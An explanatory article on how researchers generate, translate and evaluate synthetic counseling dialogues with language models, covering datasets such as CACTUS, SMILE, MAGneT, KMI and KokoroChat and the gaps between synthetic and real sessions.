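# Synthetic clinical conversations across languages and the limits of synthetic data for mental health

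## What synthetic clinical conversations are and why they are made

A synthetic clinical conversation is a written dialogue between someone seeking help and a helper, with both sides written by a large language model. Mental health researchers use these dialogues in place of therapy and counseling transcripts, which are confidential, expensive to prepare and, in most languages, barely available. They use the dialogues to train and test chatbots, and they use the same techniques to simulate patients for student counselors to practice with. Most of the dialogues so far are in English or Chinese. Researchers who need another language either translate existing dialogues or have a model generate new ones.

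An invented example shows why synthetic clinical conversations are hard to judge. A woman writes to a counselor that she has woken at four every morning since March, and that she told her sister she had flu to get out of a birthday dinner. The counselor replies that keeping up the excuse sounds tiring, and asks what goes through her mind at four. The woman answers that she mostly counts the things she has neglected, and adds that it helps to have told somebody.

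A reader cannot tell whether this woman exists. Her lines could come from a real client, a trainee acting a part, or a language model following a patient profile (a written description of symptoms, severity, history and manner of speaking, also called a persona). The reader also cannot tell whether the illness is portrayed correctly. Early waking and withdrawal from family both fit depression, but the portrayal may be much too mild if the profile specified a severe episode. Her last remark is weak evidence that the reply helped, because a real client might say it out of politeness, and a model that writes both sides can have the client express relief at that point whatever the counselor said.

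### Who is speaking

Counseling datasets fall into four kinds, depending on where the words came from. The table gives one example of each, with utterance counts from *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026).

| Kind | Person seeking help | Helper | Example | Average utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Someone with a trouble of their own | A person offering support | ESConv (English) | 29.5 |
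| Role-played | A person acting or writing a part | A person acting or writing a part | KokoroChat (Japanese) | 91.2 |
| Semi-real | A language model, replacing a real client's words | A real counselor | PsyDial (Chinese) | 75.6 |
| Synthetic | A language model | A language model | CACTUS (English) | 30.5 |

Datasets of real conversations can contain peer support instead of therapy. ESConv, for example, consists of chats between help-seekers and trained peer supporters. Peer support is help from someone who is not acting as a clinician and who has often been through similar trouble.

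In role-play no patient is present, but two people still react to each other. Trained counselors played both parts in KokoroChat's hour-long text sessions. AnnoMI contains 133 filmed English demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a counseling style in which the counselor draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. In some role-played data, a single author wrote the whole conversation from a case description, without any interaction.

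Semi-real dialogues keep part of a human exchange, while the rest is acted or regenerated. PsyDial's developers kept counselors' messages from an online platform and had a language model rewrite the clients' messages to protect the clients. Qi and Inaba found that the rewritten clients behave much like those in fully synthetic dialogues. They disclose at length near the start and give few brief answers.

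CACTUS is entirely synthetic. A single model wrote each conversation from a client intake form and a plan for cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). CBT is a structured treatment in which therapist and client examine how thoughts, feelings and actions affect one another, then test and change the unhelpful ones.

Published catalogs apply such labels inconsistently. Gong and colleagues classify AnnoMI as semi-real, but it is role-play, since people acted every line. *AROMA* (2026), an analysis of 13 support datasets, describes KokoroChat as counselors talking with crowd-workers, but Suzuki, Qi and Inaba (2026), in *Multilingual KokoroChat*, say the participants were professional and trainee counselors. Even in principle, the labels have no sharp boundaries. Bedrick, Doğruöz and Nisioi (2025), in *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts*, argue that real and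 synthetic are two ends of a continuum, because even replacing the names in a genuine transcript with plausible substitutes adds invented content.

A conversation's length doesn't reliably show whether it is synthetic. Qi and Inaba list brevity among the main faults of synthetic dialogues, but two of the three human datasets they compared came from sessions designed to last an hour. The real chats in ESConv are about as short as the synthetic ones in CACTUS. Whether 30 utterances is too few depends on the type of service the dialogue is meant to imitate.

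### Why real sessions are scarce

The first reason to make synthetic conversations is confidentiality. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) cites privacy laws in the United States, the European Union and China that restrict what a clinic may do with a recorded session. Deleting names does not remove the risk, because someone could still identify the client by combining the remaining details with other records. Releasing a session publicly also requires the client's explicit consent, which clients have good reason to withhold.

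Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, examined 89 datasets drawn from real clinical work and found that the collecting institutions keep most of them private. Many of the 89 contain brain scans or diagnostic interviews. The reviewers judged only one, a Chinese collection with 38 samples from ten participants, suitable for teaching a system to respond as a therapist would.

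Large collections of real sessions do exist. *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* (Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues, 2025) used 22,337 sessions from 50 American treatment programs, collected through the platform of a company called Eleos Health. The clients had consented to secondary research by the company, which is not consent to public release. Software produced the transcripts, and when reviewers read 100 at random, 36 had problems such as unintelligible passages or lines credited to the wrong speaker.

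Typing up sessions by hand avoids some of those errors but costs far more. Psychology students transcribed the 552 German sessions behind *Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling*, and the project could afford to transcribe only about every fifth session of a treatment.

Most research then needs annotation, in which trained people label what happens in each passage. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* (Yim, Muran and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one established measure, which rates how deeply a client is engaging with their own feelings. A rater needs more than 20 hours of training and then about two hours for each 50-minute session. At that speed, one person working full time would need more than twenty years to rate a collection as large as the Eleos one on this measure alone.

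These problems are worse outside English. In *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) found 45 text datasets on mental disorders that did not come from social media. English accounts for 62.2% of them and Chinese for 17.8%. Korean, Polish, Greek, Japanese, Thai and Arabic together make up 13.3%, and the rest mix languages. These figures probably overstate the supply of counseling dialogue, since most of the 45 contain interviews, medical records or forum posts. English has the most datasets, but the review lists three Chinese datasets from clinics as public and no English ones. Mandal and colleagues found that Hindi, Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese and the major African languages were either severely underrepresented or missing.

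The gap has several causes. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (Xu and Abdullah, 2026) notes that English-language researchers could fall back on Reddit and X, while many other languages have few online communities where people discuss mental health. Annotators are also harder to find because they must know both the language and the therapy.

Counseling data can be scarce even in Spanish, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. The first Spanish dataset of motivational interviewing appeared only in 2025, when Gunal, Yi and colleagues, in *Examining Spanish Counseling with MIDAS*, gathered 74 demonstrations and student role-plays from YouTube and paid three Spanish-speaking counselors to label them. English data would have been an imperfect substitute, because the counselors in the Spanish videos talked more relative to their clients than those in similar English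 videos and used more words about the future and about restraint. The researchers tentatively link these differences to a more directive style of care.

Chinese has more material but long lacked extended conversations. According to *Psy-Insight* (2025), an influential Chinese collection contained only single questions with single answers, and two research groups used ChatGPT to expand these into dialogues. Synthetic data has not so far closed the gap between languages. Of the 16 synthetic mental health datasets that Mandal and colleagues listed in August 2025, ten were in English and the other six in Chinese.

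### What the dialogues are for

One use of synthetic conversations is training models to reply as a counselor would. A developer can adjust an existing model on thousands of example conversations, a step called fine-tuning. *Roleplaying with Structure* used seven openly available models to generate counseling dialogues from clients' questionnaires, then fine-tuned seven smaller models on dialogues from the larger ones. A model can pick up habits from either speaker. Qi and Inaba warn that training on current synthetic data may teach rigid counselor replies and an unnaturally compressed picture of how clients open up.

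A second use is testing chatbots that people already turn to when distressed. A language model plays the patient, and the chatbot responds. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, built 30 simulated users by pairing five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as seeking help with a risky plan. Each user talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. An LLM judge, a language model that rates text in place of a human, scored the chatbots' behavior. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated adolescents, clinicians wrote the starting scenarios and stated whether each came from one case, several cases, a common pattern in practice or their own invention. Four clinicians also compared how much candidate simulators sounded like a teenager, without knowing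 which simulator had produced each conversation.

Transcripts from such tests are synthetic in the strict sense, since models wrote both sides, but the chatbot's replies are not meant as examples of good counseling.

The remaining use is practice for trainee counselors. Training programs have long relied on actors or fellow students to play patients, which takes scheduling, staff and supervision. A simulated patient is available at any hour and can be as evasive as the exercise requires. Only the patient's half of the conversation is synthetic, so the simulated patient's reactions to what the trainee writes matter most.

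### Four questions about a dialogue

Evaluations of synthetic clinical conversations often treat four separate questions as one: whether the text is fluent, whether the conversation unfolds like a real one, whether it is clinically valid, and whether it is useful for a stated task. A conversation can meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

Fluency is the easiest to achieve. When 27 clinicians rated exchanges from the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, they marked 1% as clearly artificial and 80% as broadly plausible or apparently genuine. That is a good result for single exchanges, but it doesn't show how whole conversations compare with real ones. In this audit they were bound to differ, because the simulated users had instructions to draw out a safety failure and could stop once they got one. The audit's failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the chatbots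 fail ordinary users.

Process fidelity is how closely a dialogue resembles real support, turn by turn. Gong and colleagues found that synthetic dialogues often end believably, but the two speakers respond to each other less than people do. The experts who compared ChatGPT's counseling sessions with human ones for *Psy-Insight* complained of shallow empathy and too little emotional exchange, which can be easy to miss when the prose is smooth.

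A dialogue is clinically valid if it shows the condition and the treatment it is supposed to show. Depression is commonly measured with the BDI-II, the second version of the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, with higher scores meaning more severe depression. When a patient profile specifies a score, as the profiles used by Xu and Abdullah do, a reader can check the conversation against it. The standard for treatment is the therapy's own procedure. Prolonged exposure, for instance, is a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient repeatedly recounts the traumatic memory and gradually approaches safe situations they have been avoiding. A conversation in which the therapist kindly steers the patient away from the memory could be fluent and lifelike but would be a poor example of prolonged exposure.

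In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 played a patient with depressive symptoms and described the patient's emotions in formal, diagnostic language. The symptoms were easy to recognize, but expert clinicians found the manner inauthentic.

An unrealistic dialogue can still be useful, depending on the task. Bedrick and colleagues point out that a conversation written by one author may be adequate for studying the words and medical content of a consultation, but unsuitable for studying how speakers take turns. Realism also doesn't guarantee usefulness. Louie and colleagues refined their simulated patients with counseling experts, then had 94 novice counselors practice with them in a single 75-minute session. Those who also received automated feedback asked better questions and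 reflected clients' words back more skillfully. Among those who only practiced, measured empathy fell by about half a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that novices without feedback had little cue to keep trying to be empathetic because the simulated patients reacted much the same whether or not a reply showed empathy.

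## How a language model generates a counseling dialogue

A language model writes by continuing the text it receives. To get a counseling dialogue, researchers give the model instructions, called a prompt, and some material about a client. In the earliest methods, they asked for the whole conversation at once. In later methods, they use separate prompts for the client and counselor, split the counselor's work among several prompts, or have a second program choose what kind of reply comes next.

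### Expanding one question and answer

PsyQA is a public collection of Chinese forum posts about personal troubles, each with one or more long written answers. *SMILE* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2023) turned these posts into conversations. The researchers removed forum expressions such as "thread starter," cut each question and answer to 1,800 characters, and told ChatGPT to rewrite the pair as at least ten exchanges, each with one message from a help-seeker and one from a supporter. Software checked the format and the number of turns. The dataset has 55,165 dialogues.

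Starting from a real post makes the dialogues more varied. Qiu and colleagues generated 500 dialogues from real posts, 500 from a prompt with no source material, and 500 from a prompt that named one of 60 topics. They divided the number of distinct word pairs in each set by the total number of word pairs. The result was 0.21 with no source material, 0.30 with a topic, and 0.44 with a post. The original posts and answers scored 0.59, though this measure favors shorter texts.

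The researchers' claim that the dialogues are lifelike has less support. They compared numerical representations of each dialogue and its source post and found them very similar. This shows that the rewriting preserved the content, but not that the dialogues resemble the way people talk.

The method's main weakness is that the advice is complete before the conversation exists. It comes from the forum answer, whose writer had no chance to ask the poster anything. ChatGPT spreads this advice over ten or more replies and invents client messages to go between them, but nothing the client says can change the advice. Qiu and Lan (2024), two members of the same team, later made a similar criticism in *Interactive Agents*. They argue that rewriting posts or counseling reports fails to capture how counselor and client influence each other.

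### One model writes the whole script

CACTUS (2024) replaced the forum answer with a client form and a treatment plan. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) reproduces its forms and planning prompt. One form describes a 45-year-old office worker who runs for pleasure but has become convinced that she can't run far. It also covers her education, medical history, friends and family. Each client has a positive, neutral or negative attitude to counseling. The planning prompt asks for one of twelve CBT techniques, such as questioning the evidence for a belief, and a session plan based on it. GPT-4o then writes the whole dialogue. According to *Roleplaying with Structure*, the dataset contains almost a million utterances.

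Suppose a patient profile describes the woman who told her sister she had flu. She is 41, has a BDI-II score of 34, in the severe range, and finds it hard to talk about herself. She believes her family has a better time without her, and the plan is to question the evidence for that belief. When a single model writes the script, she writes that the birthday dinner was better without her. The counselor asks what makes her sure, and she answers, "Well, my sister did ring twice that evening to see how I was." The counselor asks what that might mean, and she replies, "Maybe she missed me. I hadn't thought of it that way."

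The client recovers in two replies because the model wrote her answers with the plan in its prompt. The plan called for evidence against her belief, so the model made up the phone calls, which appear nowhere in her profile. Her reluctance to talk disappeared because it would have delayed the plan. The method reliably produces a coherent session with a suitable ending, but the client offers no resistance for the counselor to work through.

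A fixed plan can cause trouble even when the client has a separate prompt. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych reran CACTUS with separate models as client and counselor. In one session, the client, a 51-year-old business professional, was anxious about a friend's visit. The counselor asked about the worst that could happen. This worked at first, but the counselor kept asking after the client had begun to rethink the situation.

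### Two models take turns

Now suppose one model receives the woman's profile and writes only her messages, while another writes only the counselor's. She again says that the dinner was better without her, and the counselor asks what makes her sure. "I don't know. It just was," she says. The counselor asks whether anyone got in touch that evening, and she answers, "Not that I remember." The counselor model can't invent a helpful phone call for her to remember, so it has to try something else. This setup is closer to a real counselor's situation, but it creates two new problems.

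A speaker may gradually stop behaving as the prompt describes, a problem called role drift. After a dozen exchanges, the conversation contains far more counseling language than the client's profile does, and the client may start to imitate it: "Perhaps we both need to be kinder to ourselves. Have you tried keeping a journal?" Few studies have directly measured role drift in counseling dialogues. To prevent one obvious form of it, *Roleplaying with Structure* and *MAGneT* instruct the simulated client in the prompt not to write the counselor's lines.

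The other problem is ending the session, because each model answers every message it gets. The woman says thank you, the counselor tells her to be gentle with herself this week, she says "You too," and the counselor thanks her for coming. The goodbyes continue until the software stops them.

Qiu and Lan made SimPsyDial, a set of 1,000 Chinese conversations in which GPT-4 played both client and counselor. Four counselors wrote the client profiles from PsyQA posts, adding personality traits and a level of resistance to counseling. The client prompt limits each message to one or two sentences and has the client reveal the problem step by step. The counselor prompt divides the session into exploration, insight and action. Software rejects any counselor reply that exceeds 200 Chinese characters or contains a numbered list.

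The profiles affected what the clients wrote. On average, 41% of the words in a profile appeared in that client's messages, compared with 28% when the researchers matched clients with profiles at random. But repeating words from a profile is only a small part of acting it out. Qiu and Lan warn that models trained to follow instructions may leave out important circumstances such as suicide risk.

Their sessions were also much too short. The client prompt specifies 50 exchanges, and the real sessions used for comparison average 40, but those in SimPsyDial average 13. A session stops when the counselor uses one of ten phrases, including "take care," "keep it up" and "next time." This rule prevents endless goodbyes, but it could also cut off a session in which the counselor says "next time you feel like this." The other models Qiu and Lan tried, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2, did worse than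 GPT-4 because they either wrote overly long messages or finished too early.

### Starting from clinical questionnaires

SQPsych, the method in *Roleplaying with Structure*, also uses two speakers but takes its profiles from clinical data. The data cover 2,090 people in Marburg and Münster, Germany, some with major depression and others in a comparison group. Software turns each coded answer into a sentence. In one example file, the person is sad all the time, expects to be punished and wakes one to two hours early.

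The terms of access forbid sending this data to companies such as OpenAI, so the researchers used open models that they could run on their own hardware. A typical 15-exchange conversation took about three minutes to generate. Each model played therapist and client through separate prompts, but both prompts included the questionnaire answers. The therapist therefore starts with information that a real one would have to draw out, which reduces the benefit of separating the speakers.

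The therapist ends a session by writing a special marker, which the software ignores until the conversation has reached 15 exchanges. Sessions average 15.5 exchanges with Qwen2.5, 15.9 with Nemotron and 24.6 with Llama 3.3, so the minimum probably determines the length of Qwen2.5 and Nemotron sessions more than the conversation does.

Two therapists with graduate degrees in psychology rated 35 conversations, five from each model. They scored the simulated therapist out of 18 for skills such as paraphrasing, validating emotions and examining beliefs, and the simulated client out of 8. They also scored conversations that the models had generated without the questionnaire answers, and they did not know which conversations had used the answers.

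| Model | Therapist, with questionnaires | Therapist, without | Client, with questionnaires | Client, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 15.3 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Large | 15.2 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Command A | 14.8 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Nemotron | 13.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| QwQ | 11.3 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |

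The therapist scored higher with questionnaires in six of the seven models. This evidence is weak because each average comes from five conversations and the raters agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement).

The client scores changed little, but they could hardly have shown a clinical improvement. The four items cover whether the client wrote concisely, hesitated naturally, used simple language and let the therapist close the session. None measures whether the client seems depressed, or as depressed as the questionnaire indicates, so a cheerful client could earn all eight points.

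Another expert, who commented on the conversations without scoring them, did notice that clients with depression often criticized themselves, while clients from the comparison group mostly mentioned tiredness and ordinary stress. This is some evidence of clinical validity, but it doesn't show that a severe profile produces a more severe portrayal than a mild one.

Language models gave the therapists higher scores than human raters did. For the same 35 conversations, the average scores from four LLM judges ranged from 15.8 to 16.8, depending on which model had generated the conversations, while the human averages ranged from 11.3 to 15.3. The LLM judges' scores therefore also differed much less between good and poor conversations.

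The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on each model's conversations. When answering without reasoning first, all seven copies did worse than the original on 1,612 questions from counselor practice exams, scoring 0.42 to 0.51 against the original's 0.54. Some did better than the original on narrower CBT questions. For example, the copy trained on Gemma's conversations scored 0.55 at identifying distorted thinking, while the original scored 0.43.

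Experts also compared replies to 120 difficult messages without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the Gemma-trained model to the original Llama and to a model trained on CACTUS. They also preferred it to a model trained on Psych8k, a set of real counseling exchanges rewritten by GPT-4, although many of those comparisons were ties.

Some preferences depended on the rater's view of therapy. For a message from a parent whose adult daughter had asked for space, one expert chose the reply that explored what being "involved" meant to the parent. Another chose the reply that said plainly that the daughter was entitled to set limits.

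Each test message called for only one reply, so the results give little evidence about whether the model could conduct a whole session. No patients took part in the test.

### Several agents share the counselor's work

MAGneT divides the counselor's task among several agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions. Before the session, a planning agent taken from CACTUS writes a CBT plan. At each turn, five agents draft a reply:

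- one reflects the client's words back,
- one asks a question,
- one suggests a solution,
- one reassures the client that the reaction is normal,
- one explains something about the problem or its treatment.

A technique agent then chooses which of the five approaches to use, and a final agent combines the drafts into one message. If the woman says "I don't know. It just was," the technique agent might choose reflection and a question but not the suggested solution. A single model simulates the client, using an intake form and a positive, neutral or negative attitude.

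Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych ran MAGneT mainly on Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o mini as the technique agent. They simulated 150 CACTUS clients with three attitudes each and obtained 442 usable sessions of 20 exchanges. Seven licensed clinical psychologists in India compared 50 of these with sessions that a simpler method had generated for the same clients. Two psychologists judged each pair on nine aspects, including safety, authenticity and support, without knowing which method had produced which session. They preferred MAGneT 77.2% of the time, averaged across the nine aspects.

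The extra agents account for at most part of that margin. The counselor in the simpler method had a short general instruction and saw only the conversation so far, while MAGneT's agents also had the client's intake form and a treatment plan. The psychologists did not compare MAGneT with a single model that had the same information.

GPT-4o made that comparison by scoring the sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which rates a therapist's skills from 0 to 6. MAGneT beat a single Llama 3 8B instructed to do all the same tasks, scoring 3.98 to 3.51 for understanding the client. But a single Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters beat MAGneT on every skill, and by more than a point on interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration. Dividing the work therefore seems most useful when researchers can only run a small model. One drawback is that MAGneT generates 3.6 times as much text as the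 simpler methods.

Each agent also depends on how the other agents' output is written. When the researchers switched from Llama to Qwen2.5 7B, MAGneT fell behind CACTUS on focus and strategy, which they attribute to the way the plans were written. Llama had listed techniques under clear labels that the technique agent could pick out. Qwen blended them into a continuous description, and the technique agent sometimes followed one visible cue and missed the overall aim.

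GPT-4o, the judge, estimated that clients with a negative attitude ended MAGneT sessions with less positive emotion than they had at the start. But the psychologists preferred MAGneT's sessions with these clients in at least 76% of comparisons on every aspect. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych suggest that the judge mistook painful feelings, which a good counselor may draw out, for signs of a bad session. However, the psychologists were mostly assessing the counselor's technique, so their preference doesn't show that such clients would feel better.

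The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MAGneT sessions with 90 simulated clients and had it counsel 50 others. GPT-4o scored it about 0.4 of a point out of 6 higher (6.9% of the full rating scale) than models trained on the older methods' sessions. Psychologists who compared 50 pairs of sessions also favored the MAGneT-trained model over the strongest competing model. On multiple-choice counseling questions, the differences between the models were negligible.

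Every session in these comparisons had a simulated client. The ratings can show which of two synthetic sessions is better, but not whether either is good enough for a real client or how a client would fare over several weeks.

In the more recent system described in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026), agents also criticize and rewrite messages during a session, then adjust the counselor's strategies for later sessions.

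### A trained predictor chooses the next move

In MAGneT, a language model chooses the technique based on its general training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) wanted those choices to follow what therapists do, so they trained a separate predictor for *KMI*, a set of 1,000 Korean dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing.

The topics come from a Korean counseling forum. GPT-4 scored 7,530 posts for how specific they were and how well they suited this kind of counseling, and the researchers drew 1,000 from the 3,098 with the top score. Each therapist turn then takes four steps:

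1. Software translates the recent conversation into English.
2. The predictor reads the last six messages and names the three most likely next moves out of eight, such as a simple reflection, an open question or advice.
3. A rule takes the likeliest move that would not make three of the same kind, or three questions, in a row.
4. GPT-4 writes a Korean message of that type, guided by examples from Korean textbooks.

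Suppose the counselor has asked the woman two questions and received two short answers. Even if the predictor ranks another question first, the rule forbids it, so GPT-4 might instead write a reflection such as "It felt easier to stay away than to find out."

The predictor learned from AnnoMI, so it imitates therapists in filmed English demonstrations rather than real sessions. Its three guesses included the demonstrator's move 71% of the time, compared with 37.5% for three random guesses. The simulated therapists give advice in only 43 messages in the whole dataset. They offer 1.8 reflections for every question, close to the two-to-one ratio considered good in a standard manual for motivational interviewing.

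Four Korean counselors rated 100 of the dialogues. On a five-point scale, the therapists averaged 4.40 for working as the client's partner, and the sessions averaged 3.74 for effectiveness. The scores were higher than those for AnnoMI's demonstrations, but the raters read AnnoMI in a machine translation that they found far less fluent.

The client can drift out of character even when the therapist is steered. Kim and colleagues found that when a therapist led the conversation away from the original post, the client tended to follow. The dialogue could then become shallow or wander, losing the details that made the case specific. GPT-4 also left out violent or extreme content from some posts, which may have made the most serious cases less realistic.

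The prompts also encourage recovery. The client's instructions describe "change talk," the things people say when they are moving toward a change, and call for it if the counselor has inspired a willingness to change. The therapist's instructions are to finish once the client's concerns seem resolved. MAGneT's client may end the session when the negative thoughts have been resolved or no more counseling is needed. Rules like these favor a happy ending, even though separate models can't plan the whole conversation in advance. Real clients often leave a session with the problem unsolved.

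### Keeping the real counselor and replacing the client

To protect the client's privacy, PsyDial masks the client's messages and uses a language model to replace them, but it does not simulate the counselor. *Words Caught in the Heart* (2026) describes the procedure as retrieve, mask, reconstruct and refine.

The new client messages are hard to generate because they must fit replies that already exist. Suppose a real counselor wrote, "Six weeks is a long time to keep that from your sister." The model has to write a message that mentions a secret, a sister and six weeks. If the original client took several hesitant messages to admit this, the model may put it all into one clear statement. That could help explain the long early disclosures that Qi and Inaba noticed in PsyDial.

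The same example shows a limit to the privacy protection. The counselor's reply still mentions the sister and the six weeks, and changing those details would mean altering the human half of the conversation.

PsyDial needs no rule for ending a session because the original session already has an ending, but it relies on a supply of real sessions, which most languages lack.

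## Translating dialogues and generating them directly in other languages

Researchers who lack real sessions in a language can translate dialogues from another language. They can also outline what the speaker is doing in each message and have a model write new messages from that outline, or prompt a model to write in the target language from the start.

### Combining several translations

KokoroChat is a good candidate for translation. It contains 6,589 role-played sessions, and the person who played the client rated each one. *Beyond Reflection* (2026) reports that the rating has 20 items scored from 0 to 5, for a maximum of 100. Developers can therefore select the sessions that the clients rated highest.

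Suzuki and colleagues translated the sessions into English and Chinese. No single model was best on every passage, so they combined the work of several:

1. Three models each translate the whole session, with instructions to use polite, natural language suited to counseling. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 for English. For Chinese, Qwen-Plus replaced Grok-4.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the Japanese session and all three translations. For each message, it lists the strengths and weaknesses of each version.
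3. Gemini then writes a new translation of the message, combining the strengths and keeping terms consistent across the session.

Picking the best of the three versions for each message would have been simpler, but the counselor's vocabulary and tone could then have changed between messages.

The researchers compared the combined translation with each single model's version on 100 messages from ten sessions. Five native speakers judged the Chinese, and crowd-workers in English-speaking countries judged the English. In both languages, the combined translation won more often than it lost against every model. The systems' automatic quality scores were nearly the same. On one scale from 0 to 25, where lower is better, the combined English translation scored 3.345 and the best single model scored 3.356.

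The human judges never saw the original Japanese, so they could tell whether a message read naturally but not whether it was accurate. In one case, a counselor had asked what first made the client think that other people were speaking badly of them. Qwen translated this as a question about when the client had started to think so. Gemini detected the mistake and kept the original question, but some judges preferred Qwen's version because it sounded more conversational.

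Suzuki and colleagues argue that naturalness matters more than strict accuracy for training AI counselors, but that is doubtful in a case like this one. To answer what set off a belief, a client has to look at the evidence for it. The smoother translation changes the question to when the belief began, which the client can answer with just a date, and a model trained on that translation would learn to ask that instead.

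Smaller changes can also affect how a speaker comes across. In one Japanese session, the counselor hedges when expressing sympathy, saying roughly "I feel I can relate." Gemini praised a Chinese draft meaning "I understand a little" because it kept this modesty, but its final version drops the hedge and means "I can understand your feelings." The judges still strongly preferred the final version to the drafts, and the researchers present it as a success.

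In Grok's English version of another session, the client doesn't want to show "my uncool side"; in the combined version, it is "a pathetic side of myself." A clinician might read "uncool" as embarrassment and "pathetic" as self-contempt. Gong and colleagues, who used English translations of two Chinese datasets to label emotions, warn that translation may blur or change such distinctions.

The models' safety filters blocked the translation of seven sessions into English and 24 into Chinese, leaving 6,582 and 6,565 sessions. The losses are less than half a percent of each set, but they are unlikely to be random. Suzuki and colleagues do not describe the blocked sessions. If mentions of suicide or abuse triggered the filters, the translated sets are missing some of the sessions most important for training a counseling model.

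### Whether signs of illness survive translation

Even a fluent translation could remove the wording that reveals depression. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested for this effect in eight collections of online posts with labels for depression or suicidal thoughts. The posts were in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. The researchers used NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, to translate each post into English and back into its original language. Seven language models then predicted the labels from both the original and the back-translated posts.

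Translation made the task harder. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.94 to 0.87 on the Portuguese posts and from 0.84 to 0.77 on the Spanish ones. The score of R1, a smaller open model, usually dropped about twice as much.

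Raihan and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the language and on the quality of the translation, but their figures for the strongest models do not support this. With these prompts, GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 0.06 on all eight collections. The Portuguese posts had kept most of their meaning through both translations, with a similarity score of 0.86 out of 1, while the Spanish posts scored only 0.36. Translations that differ this much should not reduce a model's performance by the same amount.

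The paper also reports Claude's Bengali results inconsistently. After translation, the score rises from 0.84 to 0.85 in the text but falls from 0.91 to 0.85 in the tables. Translation probably did some harm, but the size of the loss needs checking.

The test was also harsher than translating KokoroChat, because each post went through two translations by a weaker system. A short post also gives a model less context than a long session, where a client may mention the same symptom several times.

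An earlier study, *Leveraging LLMs for Translating and Classifying Mental Health Data* (Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos, 2024), translated only from English into Greek. It used GPT-3.5 to translate 3,553 Reddit posts and to classify both versions by severity of depression. The average F1 score was 0.17 in English and 0.16 in Greek. GPT-3.5 classified the English originals so poorly that the comparison gives little information about how much translation harms classification.

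Translated text often has stiff or foreign-sounding wording, which linguists call translationese. *The Art of Asking* (2025) warns that LLM judges used to check translations may have learned from so much translated text that they prefer this wording. Such a judge could approve a Thai or Bengali dialogue that a native speaker would find odd.

### Rebuilding a dialogue from its intentions

Translationese arises because a translator follows the source sentence by sentence. Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting*, tried to avoid it by discarding the original wording. They ran all three steps of their method, Dialogue Act Script, with GPT-4o models.

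In the encoding step, the model labels each message with one of 15 dialogue acts, such as informing, suggesting or rejecting, and records only the essential details. A waiter's remark about the restaurant's well-known margaritas becomes `inform(subject=restaurant, attribute=famous, object=Cuervo_Gold_margaritas)`. In the localization step, the model changes details that would seem foreign, so for Italy the margaritas become a Negroni. In the decoding step, it writes a new Italian message from the altered code. The model also writes short biographies of the speakers, which help it keep their tone and formality consistent.

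Vasselli and colleagues applied the method to 80 everyday English dialogues. Two native speakers each of Italian, German and Chinese compared the results with professional translations and with the output of a single GPT-4o prompt that asked for translation and cultural adaptation together. The table shows which version they found more culturally Italian, German or Chinese. The remaining answers were "both" or "neither."

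| Language | Preferred Dialogue Act Script to professional translation | Preferred professional translation | Preferred Dialogue Act Script to single prompt | Preferred single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 85.4% | 3.1% | 62.5% | 10.0% |
| German | 71.5% | 2.3% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Chinese | 68.5% | 9.0% | 55.0% | 17.5% |

The results for fluency and coherence were similar. Dialogues from the single prompt often still mentioned margaritas, and annotators complained of textbook language. So the separate steps seem to help, even when the same model does them all.

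The comparison with professional translators is weaker evidence for GPT-4o than it appears. The English dialogues came from websites for language learners and contained awkward phrasing and inconsistent tenses. The translators had to be faithful to the English, so they reproduced some of these faults, while GPT-4o wrote clean new sentences. The judges never saw the English, so they could not credit the translators for accuracy.

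Cleaning up a dialogue is riskier in counseling, where hesitation and vagueness can be informative. When the counselor asks the invented client from earlier what makes her sure a birthday dinner was better without her, she says, "I don't know. It just was." An encoder might record that she believes this and can't give a reason. The decoder could then preserve that content but make a brief, reluctant client sound articulate by writing, "I can't explain why, but I'm certain they had a better time without me."

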